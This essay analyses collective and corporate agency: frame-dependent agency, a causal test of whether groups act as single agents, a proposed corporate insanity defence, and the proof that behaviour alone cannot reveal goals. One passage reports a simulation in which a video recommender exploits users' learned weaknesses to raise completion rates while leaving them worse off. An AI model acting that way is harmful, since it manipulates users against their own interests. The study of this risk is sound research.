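Ludwig is most persuasive about groups that have no common task. People crossing a university lawn like short routes, but they also like grass that others have flattened. Under the right conditions, their paths come close to the network with the smallest total length, which is hard to calculate. Some researchers say that the walkers have together solved the problem of finding that network. Ludwig replies that nobody set out to solve it. For any network that appeared, someone could have described a problem that it solved, just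 as someone could invent a desire to fit whatever the lectern did.

Ludwig claims that a successful division of labour is not enough for a group to count as thinking, though he doesn't claim that a group could never think. The navigation team is a good example. Its members find the ship's position together, but we can't tell from a description of how they do so whether the team would pursue that aim another way if its instruments failed. Hutchins discusses an incident in which the team had to adapt to a change in the information available to it, and this is better evidence of a common aim than the routine is. But Ludwig could still say that the aim belonged to each of the sailors rather than to the team.

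Hutchins's approach also makes it harder to say where the thinking system ends. The chart contains the work of surveyors who never saw the ship, and he regards the gradual improvement of such tools as itself a cognitive process. So one could draw the system's boundary around the plotter, the team, the ship or several centuries of navigation.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer must make four choices before judging whether a system is an agent. They start from a widely used account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Each condition, they argue, depends on one of the observer's choices, which together form a *reference frame*.

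Suppose a private company supplies the benefits agency's software and earns a fee for every claim the program closes within a day. The program closes claims fastest when it refuses them. The agency then simplifies its application form, so fewer claims arrive with a document missing. The supplier's engineers respond by making the program stricter about blurred scans, and refusals return to their old level. The agency's clerks send out whatever decision the program produces.

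The first choice is where to draw the agent's *boundary*. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the new strictness about scans is something the agency does if the supplier counts as part of it, and otherwise something that happens to it, as when the post office loses letters.

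An observer must also choose the *causal variables*, the factors that a causal model includes. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball is not. In less obvious cases, the answer can depend on the variables chosen. If the supplier counts as part of the agency, the agency looks like the source of the new strictness in a model that contains only the form and the refusals. If the model also includes the supplier's contract, the source may turn out to be whoever set the fee. If the supplier is outside the agency, the clerks' office appears to make the decisions in a model that contains only claims and letters, but adding the program's decisions shows that the office only passes them on.

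To decide *what counts as a goal*, the observer needs a way to exclude silly ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Suppose we count something as a goal only if it predicts more than the written procedures do. If the supplier is inside the boundary, the goal of closing claims quickly counts, because it predicts the stricter scanning, which no procedure mentions. If the supplier is outside, the procedure "send whatever the program decides" already predicts everything the office does, so we don't need a goal. A more lenient standard might accept any aim that the managers sincerely endorse. The office would then have the goal of paying everyone who is entitled, wherever we drew the boundary.

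The last choice is *what counts as adaptation*. On a lenient standard, a program adapts if it pays one applicant and refuses another, because its output changes with its input. On a stricter standard, the rule connecting input to output has to change. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) defends a strict standard, on which only systems whose own activity changes their rules can be agents. If the office is taken to include the supplier, it can meet this standard, because the engineers revise the program in response to its results. Without the supplier, the office follows the same rule throughout.

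Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of the observer's perspective and cannot be an objective feature of the system. But a train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are objective facts. Similarly, once someone has made the four choices, whether the agency meets the conditions is a matter of fact.

Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choices arbitrary. A minister who wants to know whether a simpler form will reduce refusals needs to include the supplier, or the forecast will be wrong. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might choose a frame by how well it predicts and explains. They describe their argument as philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

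Their argument does show why people should keep to one frame during a dispute. A critic might include the supplier to show that the agency cleverly gets round every reform, then exclude it to conclude that the agency's own managers must have planned this. The two claims are about different systems, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Does one agent predict the group?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn Dennett's idea into a mathematical test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. On their account, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats the group as one rational agent correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions (deliberate changes in its situation). They developed the test partly because several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has.

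The test compares two models. The detailed model contains every member and their goals. The simple model contains a single decision-maker with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. A translation connects the two. For example, it might turn a thousand citizens' votes into one national policy, and a tax on some of those citizens into a change in what the nation wants.

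There are then two ways to predict the effect of an intervention. You can make the change in the detailed model, wait until no member could do better by acting differently alone, and translate the result. Or you can translate the change first and work out the single agent's best response. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if both routes give the same answer for every intervention that the translation covers:

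translated result of the change = result of the translated change.

This is more demanding than finding a goal that fits past behaviour, because the same goal has to predict what the group does when its circumstances change.

With this test alone, the lectern would still count as an agent, because if a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every action is a best response, including standing still. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy, the rule that connects what it observes with what it does, differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The lectern does the same thing in every setting, so it doesn't qualify.

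A simple thermostat fails the test too. If someone rewires the boiler so that the "on" signal cools the room, the thermostat will keep sending that signal whenever the room is cold, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would soon stop.

The condition only partly answers the complaint that the definition is too generous. Suppose a fault makes the agency's program stricter whenever engineers update the telephone system. The program's policy now changes with its surroundings, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same number still fits it. By the definition, the program is a non-trivial agent with an empty goal. To exclude such cases, an observer must also require that the utility function rule out some of the possible responses.

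### Fixed rules and shared goals

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps to a fixed policy however the mechanisms around it change, because the group's policy is then fixed too. The proof assumes that the simple model can reproduce any difference in what the members observe, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

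To see why the first assumption matters, imagine clerks who always refuse a claim without a payslip but telephone the applicant if a lease is missing. A simple model records only whether a claim is incomplete. If many employers stop issuing payslips, the office will refuse a larger share of incomplete claims because more of them lack payslips. The model will show the office becoming harsher, even though no clerk has changed policy.

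Whether the theorem applies to the benefits agency depends on where we draw the agency's boundary. If the clerks always send out what the program decides, and the program never changes, the clerks and the program together cannot form a non-trivial agent, however many clerks there are. If we include the supplier's engineers, the theorem no longer applies, because they change the program when circumstances change.

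A shared goal is not enough to make a group a single agent either. Suppose two offices both want to save as much money as possible. They save 2 million if both adopt a new form, 1 million if both keep the old one, and nothing if their forms differ. If both use the old form, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in charge of both offices would choose the new form, so the single-agent model would predict their behavior incorrectly. It would predict correctly if each office assumed the other would make the same choice.

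### An actor and a critic

A pair can also pursue a goal that neither member has. In machine learning, an *actor-critic* system consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose the actions with the highest predictions, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to get the reward itself, which is the goal of the pair.

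Suppose action A brings a reward 40% of the time and action B 70% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.4 and 0.7, and the actor chooses B. If someone changes the environment so that A brings a reward 90% of the time, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. A model with one agent that maximises reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction for every setting of a one-step version of the system.

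This solves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard way of reading incentives from a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, but the whole system seems to have one. In the single-agent model, the system does have this incentive, because the agent gets its reward by changing the state.

Something similar could happen in a benefits agency. Caseworkers might want only high scores from the auditors, while the auditors want only to forecast accurately how much money each decision will save. If the score is that forecast, the two groups together will act to save money, although nobody in either group cares about saving it. This depends on accurate forecasts. If the auditors overestimate the savings from a certain kind of refusal, the caseworkers will make more of those refusals, and the agency will no longer behave as if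 it wanted to save money.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the test on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. She benefits from some pollution at home, but less and less as it increases, and she suffers from the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

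The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Taking the other countries' pollution as given, the best level for the country is the one at which a little more pollution would make no difference to its utility. This gives

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

so if other countries pollute more, the country responds by polluting less.

The interventions reduced citizens' liking for pollution (the number a), as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution that would occur without any intervention. The table gives the average error, added up over the five countries.

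| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level that maximizes their total satisfaction. Payments make it in each citizen's interest to report honestly. The sum of satisfactions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, with coefficients A, B and D that are the sums of the citizens' a's, b's and d's. So each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes, and the model was bound to succeed. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation.

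The result for median voting is more informative. Each citizen votes for a level of pollution, and the country adopts the middle vote. Nothing guarantees that the middle vote will follow the formula for a single agent, but in the simulation it came close.

When a randomly drawn citizen decides, the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, because the draw changes pollution much more than the interventions do. Yet the chosen citizen has a perfectly consistent goal, and for that one decision her country behaves exactly as she would, so someone who knew the result of the draw could predict the country's behaviour from her preferences. The simple model fails because it leaves out the draw and assumes one lasting goal. In Abel and colleagues' terms, a different choice of causal variables would reveal an agent, though a new one with each draw.

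The 95.0% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline does not use the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without using any country's goals, might have done just as well. The simulation therefore shows that treating countries as agents can work, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Dennett's answer about the lectern requires the stance to add something we did not already have.

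The simulation also avoids the strategic voting that Moen discusses in *Redundant Group Agency*, because each country votes on a single number rather than several connected questions. Under median voting, a citizen who exaggerates can only push the middle vote further from the level she prefers, so she has no reason to lie.

Real countries are much harder to test. Their ministries, companies and courts all affect pollution, and nobody can try 1,000 taxes on a country. The model also describes only the point at which everyone has settled down, so it does not cover countries that never stop reacting to each other. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

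Even so, a single well-chosen intervention can help to locate an agent. Suppose the ministry stops paying the software supplier for fast decisions and pays it for correct ones. If the agency and its supplier together act as one agent that maximises the supplier's fee, the program should become more tolerant of blurred scans, whereas nothing should change if they only follow fixed rules. If the program does become more tolerant, we could have predicted this just as well by modelling the supplier alone, since the clerks still send out whatever the program decides. The evidence then points to an agent that includes the supplier but not the agency whose name is on the letters.

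## What it would mean for a system to be sane or insane

*The Corporate Insanity Defense*, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis (2021), describes a couple in which the man likes cool air and keeps opening a window, while the woman likes warmth and keeps closing it. Someone who watches the window from a park bench across the street for half an hour concludes that an eccentric lives there. Diamantis uses the story to show how two people can each behave sensibly while the couple behaves bizarrely. Whether the behavior looks mad depends on whether the observer treats each person or the couple as the system.

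People call a system insane for at least three reasons, none of which requires the system to feel anything. Its aims may conflict. It may have lost touch with the facts, like a headquarters that keeps sending orders to a division that surrendered last week. Or it may have aims that no reasonable person could hold, like an office that exists to use up as much ink as possible. A system can be insane in one of these senses and sane in the others. The headquarters may have a single, ordinary aim, and the ink office may be consistent and well informed.

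### A board that votes in circles

The couple has no procedure for settling the matter, but a group that votes fairly can also have conflicting aims. Suppose the three directors of the benefits agency have to choose a town for their head office, and rank the candidates as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Ashford | Bedford | Crawley |
| Director 2 | Bedford | Crawley | Ashford |
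| Director 3 | Crawley | Ashford | Bedford |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer Ashford to Bedford. Directors 1 and 2 prefer Bedford to Crawley. Directors 2 and 3 prefer Crawley to Ashford. Each director has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular.

The chair can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If the board votes on two towns and then on the winner against the third, the town that the chair holds back for the second vote always wins. For example, if the chair holds back Crawley, Ashford beats Bedford and then loses to Crawley.

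An estate agent can exploit it for money. Suppose the agency rents an office in Ashford, and each director thinks moving to a town she prefers is worth £1,000 of the agency's budget. For that fee, the estate agent offers to swap the lease for one in Crawley, and directors 2 and 3 accept. For another £1,000 he offers Bedford instead of Crawley, and directors 1 and 2 accept. For a third £1,000 he offers Ashford instead of Bedford, and directors 1 and 3 accept. The agency is now back in Ashford and £3,000 poorer. Each director voted for two of the three moves, though all of them would have preferred not to move at all.

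The board can limit the damage by looking ahead. Suppose it knows that the estate agent will make these three offers in this order and leave as soon as the board refuses one. When the board is in Crawley, a vote for Bedford is then a vote for Ashford, because the board would accept the move to Ashford once it was in Bedford. Directors 2 and 3 would rather stay in Crawley than end up in Ashford, so the board pays £1,000 to move to Crawley and stops there. A rule against moving again for five years would have much the same effect. Circular majority preferences make a group exploitable, but there is little reason to call the group insane unless it keeps paying.

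Diamantis overstates the problem when he writes that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that groups that vote will end up with bizarre courses of action. Arrow proved that no voting rule meeting certain conditions can guarantee a consistent ranking, but his proof doesn't show how often inconsistent rankings occur. If the three towns lay along one railway line and each director wanted a short journey from her home on the line, their votes would not go in a circle, because the middle director's favourite would win, as the median voter theorem predicts.

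### One goal at a time

Most organisations do not vote on their conflicting aims. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a shifting coalition of people who want different things and never fully agree. They found that firms cope by attending to conflicting goals one after another. Gaba and Joseph explain in *Content and process* that managers have a target for each goal. When results fall short of one target, managers work on that goal until results are good enough, then turn to another. Cyert and March called this a "quasi-resolution" of conflict, because the underlying disagreement remains.

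Later studies support the idea, with qualifications. Henrich Greve and others found that firms react to poor results on a less important goal only when they are doing well on a more important one. Greve thought this saves managers effort and quarrels, because they don't have to weigh the goals against each other, but may lead to worse decisions. Gaba and Greve found a different pattern in airlines, where safety and profit conflict, at least in the short term, because replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records is expensive. Airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when their profits were also low. Their explanation is that managers who fear for the firm's survival put the goal that seems essential to it first, and safety seems essential because an accident could destroy the firm.

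Pursuing goals one at a time can be good management or a kind of disorder, depending on whether the organisation can meet all its targets at once. Suppose that when clerks at the benefits agency spend h hours on each claim, they wrongly refuse 20 − 4h per cent of applicants, and applicants wait 4 + 3h days for a decision. The agency aims to wrongly refuse no more than 8 per cent and to keep the wait to 16 days. At 2 hours per claim, clerks wrongly refuse 12 per cent, so the managers raise the time to 3 hours. Wrongful refusals fall to 8 per cent and the wait is 13 days, so the agency meets both targets without anyone deciding how many days of waiting a wrongful refusal is worth.

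Now suppose a minister cuts the target for waiting to 10 days. To meet it, clerks can spend at most 2 hours on a claim, but they still need at least 3 to meet the target for refusals. Managers who pursue one goal and then the other will keep switching between 2 hours and 3, retraining their staff each time. To an outsider, the agency will resemble the couple with the window. The managers would do better to pick either figure and keep to it.

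More money could end the switching, since extra clerks would shorten the wait no matter how long each claim took. Gaba and Joseph describe spare resources as another way firms live with conflict, because the extra resources let projects with different goals coexist. They acknowledge that research on taking goals in turn does not account for cases where a firm can meet one goal only at the expense of another. Taking goals in turn looks most like madness in those cases, and a sane agency would at least notice that it kept returning to the same two policies.

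### Bateson and Lake Erie

A system with one consistent aim can still lose touch with the facts if it doesn't correct its false beliefs. A firm that overestimates next year's sales is merely mistaken if it lowers its forecast when the figures come in. It has lost touch if the figures never reach its forecasters, or reach them and change nothing.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had an unusually broad view of where such failures happen because he thought mind belongs to the whole circuit of people and their surroundings, not just to the part inside someone's head. When a man fells a tree with an axe, for example, the cut left by each stroke guides the next. Bateson argued that any account of the man's thinking that leaves out the axe, the tree and this feedback is incomplete and dangerously misleading.

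Bateson applied this to pollution in a lecture to therapists. People who care only about themselves, their organisation or their species, he said, decide that Lake Erie is a good place for their waste. They forget that they and the lake belong to the same wider mental system. If Lake Erie is "driven insane", its insanity becomes part of the larger system of their thought and experience.

Some of this is true only because of how Bateson used the word "mind". If every circuit that carries information and corrects itself is a mind or part of one, the lake qualifies by definition, and no measurement could show otherwise. According to Harries-Jones's *A Recursive Vision* (1995), Bateson thought ecology had to be explained mainly through patterns of information, and that the materialist framework dominant in the science would make errors worse. A chemist could show that the lake was short of oxygen,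 but we could not tell from that alone whether it was insane.

Bateson's claim about feedback is easier to test. If people foul a lake because they don't notice the circuit that connects them to it, towns that discharge sewage near their own drinking water supply should treat it more thoroughly than towns whose sewage drifts to their neighbours. But ordinary self-interest predicts the same thing. To separate the two explanations, someone could show the second group of towns what their sewage does downstream. A town that responds by cleaning it up had lost touch with the facts, whereas one that cleans it up only when its neighbours make it pay already knew enough and had a different aim.

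The insecticide DDT, another of Bateson's examples, shows how slowly a circuit can correct itself. Scientists knew by 1950 that it was seriously toxic to many animals besides insects. By then manufacturers had invested heavily in it, some insects were becoming immune, and the animals that normally ate them were dying. Governments began to restrict it only around 1970, the year Bateson told a committee of the Hawaii State Senate that it was reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed. Ospreys and bald eagles recovered after the restrictions. The people, birds and chemicals in this system were still partly connected, but the correction took some twenty years.

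### Strange aims and wicked ones

Diamantis cites a rough test by the legal scholar Stephen Morse for whether someone's aims are sane. The test is whether any sense can be made of the aims in their social context, and whether any reasonable person could hold them. Morse treats having sane aims as part of rationality, along with choosing sensible means.

The test is hard to apply to institutions because they inherit aims from people long dead, and an aim may look senseless to an observer who doesn't know its history. For example, a charity might spend its whole income on ringing a bell in a deserted village. No trustee would choose that aim today, but it makes sense to anyone who knows that the founder once got lost there in fog.

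A wicked aim can make sense too. In the months before a food poisoning outbreak that killed nine people, the Peanut Corporation of America detected salmonella in its own products at least twelve times. It kept shipping them and told customers they were safe. Cleaning the production lines and recalling the products would have cost money, and the prosecutor attributed the company's conduct to greed, an aim everyone can understand. On this account, the company also knew the relevant facts and its aims did not conflict, so it was sane in all three senses.

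### The corporate insanity defence

Diamantis argues that American courts should let some companies plead insanity. The statutes offer the defence to any "person" or "defendant", and both terms legally include corporations. As far as he could find, no company had ever tried it.

American jurisdictions use two main tests of insanity. Under a *volitional test*, defendants are insane if a mental disease or defect left them without substantial capacity to obey the law. Under a *cognitive test*, they are insane if it left them without substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct was wrong or criminal. After a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to assassinate President Reagan, Congress dropped the volitional test from federal law, though some states still use it.

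To apply the volitional test to a company, Diamantis asks in *Criminally Insane Corporations* whether it can control its staff, instead of whether it has a will. A kleptomaniac may steal despite sincerely resolving not to. A company shows similar resolve by training its employees, monitoring them and punishing offenders. If an employee commits a crime despite an excellent programme of this kind, Diamantis thinks the company lacked substantial capacity to prevent it. His example is the engineering firm Siemens, which pleaded guilty in a bribery case in 2008 and built up a compliance department of 600 people. A few years later, he recounts, Siemens reported that it had found several more employees engaged in corruption.

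On the cognitive test, Diamantis argues that a company's culture can leave it unable to appreciate that its conduct is criminal, even if none of its employees is insane. Managers at the bank Wells Fargo, for example, pressed staff to sell eight accounts to every customer, and for years employees opened accounts without customers' permission. Bankers who sold the most became managers, while those who saw something wrong resigned or lost their jobs for selling too little. The bank's system of rewards therefore removed the people who recognised the problem. This is a good example of how an organisation loses touch with the facts, but it is less clear that it should excuse the bank. Diamantis would deny the defence to any company whose managers created such a culture on purpose.

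Diamantis's leading example of senseless corporate conduct comes from the prosecution of Sun-Diamond Growers of California in the 1990s. An employee channelled company money to a political campaign to help a personal friend. The company had almost nothing to gain from the politician's success, and the payments exposed it to prosecution. In 1998 a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld its conviction over the campaign money. The judges remarked that only a prosecutor's discretion protects a company from indictment when an employee has deceived it. Diamantis describes the offence as bribery, but a later opinion by Judge Rogers records that the company's conviction under the law on gifts to officials was overturned. Whether Sun-Diamond would pass his volitional test depends on how hard it had tried to control its staff.

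Diamantis does not extend the insanity defence to corporate "psychopathy", meaning a ruthless pursuit of profit without concern for the suffering it causes, for three reasons. First, the American Law Institute's model code excludes conditions that appear only as repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Second, companies choose to organise themselves around profit, and courts do not usually excuse people who lose their inhibitions by choosing to take drugs. Third, the defence is for relatively rare conditions, whereas nearly every company seeks profit. The third reason suits a legal defence better than a general account of sanity, because a bank that ignored a risk would have lost touch with it even if every other bank did the same.

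If a company were acquitted on grounds of insanity, Diamantis would have experts replace managers and rebuild the company's controls, because he thinks judges and prosecutors lack the training to do it. Meanwhile, the state could appoint a monitor, suspend some of the company's licences or, in extreme cases, temporarily nationalise it. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Corporate Insanity Defense* quotes him as saying that these constraints would end only when the experts certified, and a court agreed, that the company was no longer dangerous. Victims could still sue for compensation. He prefers this approach to fines, which hurt innocent people and may leave the cause of the crime in place.

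Treatment makes more sense for a bad culture than for a rogue employee. The company that best fits the volitional test already has excellent controls, and Diamantis says the criminal law has no interest in rehabilitating such a company. Treatment could still help if the rogue is a senior executive whom nobody inside the company can remove. But if the rogue is a junior employee, Diamantis concedes there may be little more the company can do. There was also little evidence that imposed reforms work. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no way to measure whether its settlements with companies, which often require such reforms, helped to combat corporate crime.

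### Madness that comes from a legal rule

Some companies look insane only because American law generally attributes to a firm whatever its employees do in the course of their work. Diamantis imagines a hiring department in which one employee judges applicants fairly, another favours men, a third favours women, and a fourth tries to stop discrimination. The law would treat the company as doing all four things at once. If two employees had a fist fight at work, it would treat the company as both throwing and receiving every punch. Diamantis compares this condition to having multiple personalities, and excludes it from the insanity defence partly because almost every company would qualify.

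The same objection applies to Sun-Diamond. Without the rule, the case is about a man who misused his employer's money to help a friend, and nobody involved was insane. Diamantis largely accepts this. In an earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds*, he called the rule an unjustifiable way to ascribe mental states to companies. He proposed that juries infer a company's state of mind from the circumstances, much as they do with a person. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds* reports his view that this approach could have changed the result in Sun-Diamond. He recommends the insanity defence because judges could adopt it without waiting for new legislation.

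A useful check is to describe the conduct again without the rule and see whether anything strange is left. Very little is left in Sun-Diamond. Wells Fargo still promoted the people who opened the most accounts and lost the people who objected, whichever acts the law ascribes to it. The directors whose votes form a cycle would still lose their £3,000.

### A strange aim or a disordered pursuit

Even when a system's behavior really is strange, an observer may not be able to tell whether the system has a strange goal or a disordered way of pursuing an ordinary one. If Wells Fargo's goal was profit, opening accounts that customers had not asked for was a disordered way to pursue it, because it invited penalties and lost customers' trust. But the practice was quite efficient if the bank had the stranger goal of opening as many accounts as possible.

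Suppose the benefits agency refuses a man because his payslip is missing, although a copy is in its own archive. It then spends more on fighting his appeal than his claim is worth, and does the same to thousands of others. Here are three possible explanations:

- *Complete files*: the agency wants a complete set of documents in every file before it pays, and does not care who is entitled.
- *Missing feedback*: the agency wants to pay everyone who is entitled, but its clerks think that people without payslips rarely are. They never hear how the appeals end.
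- *Conflicting targets*: the agency wants to pay everyone who is entitled, and its clerks know that many of these people are. But they also have to close every claim within ten days, and refusing is the quickest way.

The agency is sane but strange if it wants complete files. In the other two cases it has an ordinary aim and pursues it in a disordered way. All three explanations fit the refusals so far, but they make different predictions about what would happen if something changed:

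| Change | Complete files | Missing feedback | Conflicting targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks start to receive the results of appeals | Refusals continue | Refusals fall | Refusals continue |
| Managers drop the ten-day deadline | Refusals continue | Refusals continue | Refusals fall |
| The tax office tells clerks that an applicant with no payslip is entitled | Clerks refuse | Clerks pay | Clerks pay |
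| The tax office tells clerks that an applicant with a complete file is not entitled | Clerks pay | Clerks refuse | Clerks refuse |

The messages from the tax office are the best way to tell a strange aim from a disorder, because they break the usual link between having the right documents and being entitled. The other two changes help to identify the disorder, which anyone repairing it needs to know. Sending clerks the results of appeals would be a waste of time if they already knew they were refusing the wrong people.

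Someone who favours one explanation can defend it when a prediction fails, but each defence leads to a new prediction. If the clerks ignore the tax office, a critic who thinks they lack information can say that the clerks don't trust its records. They should then pay when a source they do trust confirms the same facts. If the clerks pay, a critic who thinks the agency wants complete files can say that they counted the tax office's message as a document. They should then refuse if the tax office gives them the same information by telephone, leaving nothing to put in the file. An observer can keep testing an explanation this way as long as they can keep changing the agency's circumstances. The refusal letters alone don't allow such tests, because an agency that wanted complete files could have sent exactly the same letters as one that misjudged who was entitled.

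## Why behaviour alone does not settle what the goal is

An observer who keeps changing the benefits agency's circumstances can rule out one explanation of its refusals after another. But even if they knew what the agency would do in every possible situation, and so could predict it perfectly, they could not work out from that alone what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The observer also has to assume something about how the agency turns its aims into actions, and they cannot get that assumption from watching it.

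Their proof belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring goals from behaviour. A *reward function*, R, describes a goal by giving a number, here between −1 and 1, to each action in each situation. A *policy*, π, lists what the system does in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors and biases in that process. A perfect planner produces the policy that earns the most reward, while a forgetful or short-sighted one produces a worse policy. The planner and reward function together produce the policy, p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π.

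Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, and so produces π from R. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any goal, even with a complete record of behaviour.

### Five accounts of the same refusals

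Suppose the agency faces only two situations, a complete file and an incomplete one, and can pay or refuse in each. It pays when the file is complete and refuses when it is not. Here are five accounts of why, with the reward for each action:

| Account | Complete: pay | Complete: refuse | Incomplete: pay | Incomplete: refuse | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
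| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and always does the same |
| Competent saving | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Hampered generosity | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Undervalues paying incomplete claims by 0.28, then takes the highest |

Three different accounts of the agency's goals fit its behaviour perfectly. It could want to do exactly what it does and always succeed (the greedy account), want to do anything else and always fail (the reversed account), or want nothing (the indifferent account). Armstrong and Mindermann call these accounts degenerate, and nobody would offer them as serious explanations.

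People would argue about the other two. Under competent saving, the rewards are money, in thousands of pounds. Paying a claim costs the agency £500. Refusing a complete file leads to an appeal that costs it £800, but people with incomplete files seldom appeal, so refusing one costs only £100 on average. The agency therefore saves money by acting as it does, paying complete claims and refusing incomplete ones.

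Under hampered generosity, paying someone who is entitled is worth 1, and paying someone who is not is worth −0.2. Everyone with a complete file is entitled, and so are a third of the people with incomplete files. Paying an incomplete claim is worth 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.2) = 0.2 on average, so the agency should pay. But its clerks believe that only a tenth of the people with incomplete files are entitled. They therefore estimate that paying is worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = −0.08, and they refuse.

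A minister who wanted to help the agency achieve its aims would need to know which account is right. Better figures on who is entitled would help an agency that aims to be generous, but would be of no use to one that aims to save money. Without knowing the aims, the minister also cannot choose a policy that is sure to avoid a serious mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that any policy chosen without knowing the reward function will, for some reward function, be at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

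Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends videos. Each user has five preferences, such as a taste for certain storylines, and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video depends on how well it matches both sets, and both enter the formula in the same way, so swapping their labels would not change the predicted viewing. The labels still matter, because in the simulation only a match with preferences does the user any good. When a system had both sets and chose videos by how likely the user was to finish them, users finished about 77% of the videos but were worse off than if they had done something else. When a system always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished about 46% and were better off.

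### What more tests can and cannot do

Adding more situations to the table does not solve the problem. Suppose the tax office vouches for people with no payslip, and the clerks then pay them. This counts against the view that the agency competently pursues complete files. But a defender of the greedy account can add a reward of 1 for paying people the tax office vouches for, and the reversed and indifferent accounts can be extended just as easily. Each test rules out some combinations of goal and planner, but it does not rule out any goal independently of the planner.

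This is less of a problem for some senses of "goal" than for others. Someone who knows what the agency would do under every disturbance also knows its control goals. An agency can have several as-if goals at once, because the same behaviour can maximise several quantities. Selected functions depend on history, which is not part of the policy. The theorem matters most for intentions, because an agency can intend one thing and keep doing another.

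A disturbance test blocks an effect to see whether the system restores it. To infer an intention from the result, the tester has to assume that the system is competent. If the tax office sends an agency the missing payslips and the refusals continue, refusal may be the agency's goal, or its software may be unable to open the files.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help identify a goal from behaviour. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

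Suppose the shortest program for the agency's full policy is 10,000 characters long. Applying an account's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so any account that fits is itself a program for the policy and can't be much shorter than 10,000 characters. But turning the policy into a degenerate account takes very little extra code. The indifferent account adds a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore it. The greedy account adds a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. If these additions take 100 characters, the degenerate accounts are within 100 characters of the shortest program for the policy.

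Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function in any account that fits, and have the planner reverse the sign again before it starts, the new account is only slightly longer and predicts the same behaviour. An account in which an agency wants to help people and sometimes blunders is therefore about as simple as one in which it wants to harm them and almost always blunders.

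The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account is the single character 0 and every other account is enormously long. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any account by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate accounts are short, and prove that the degenerate accounts are among the simplest in those languages. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem, though ordinary programming languages all seem to qualify.

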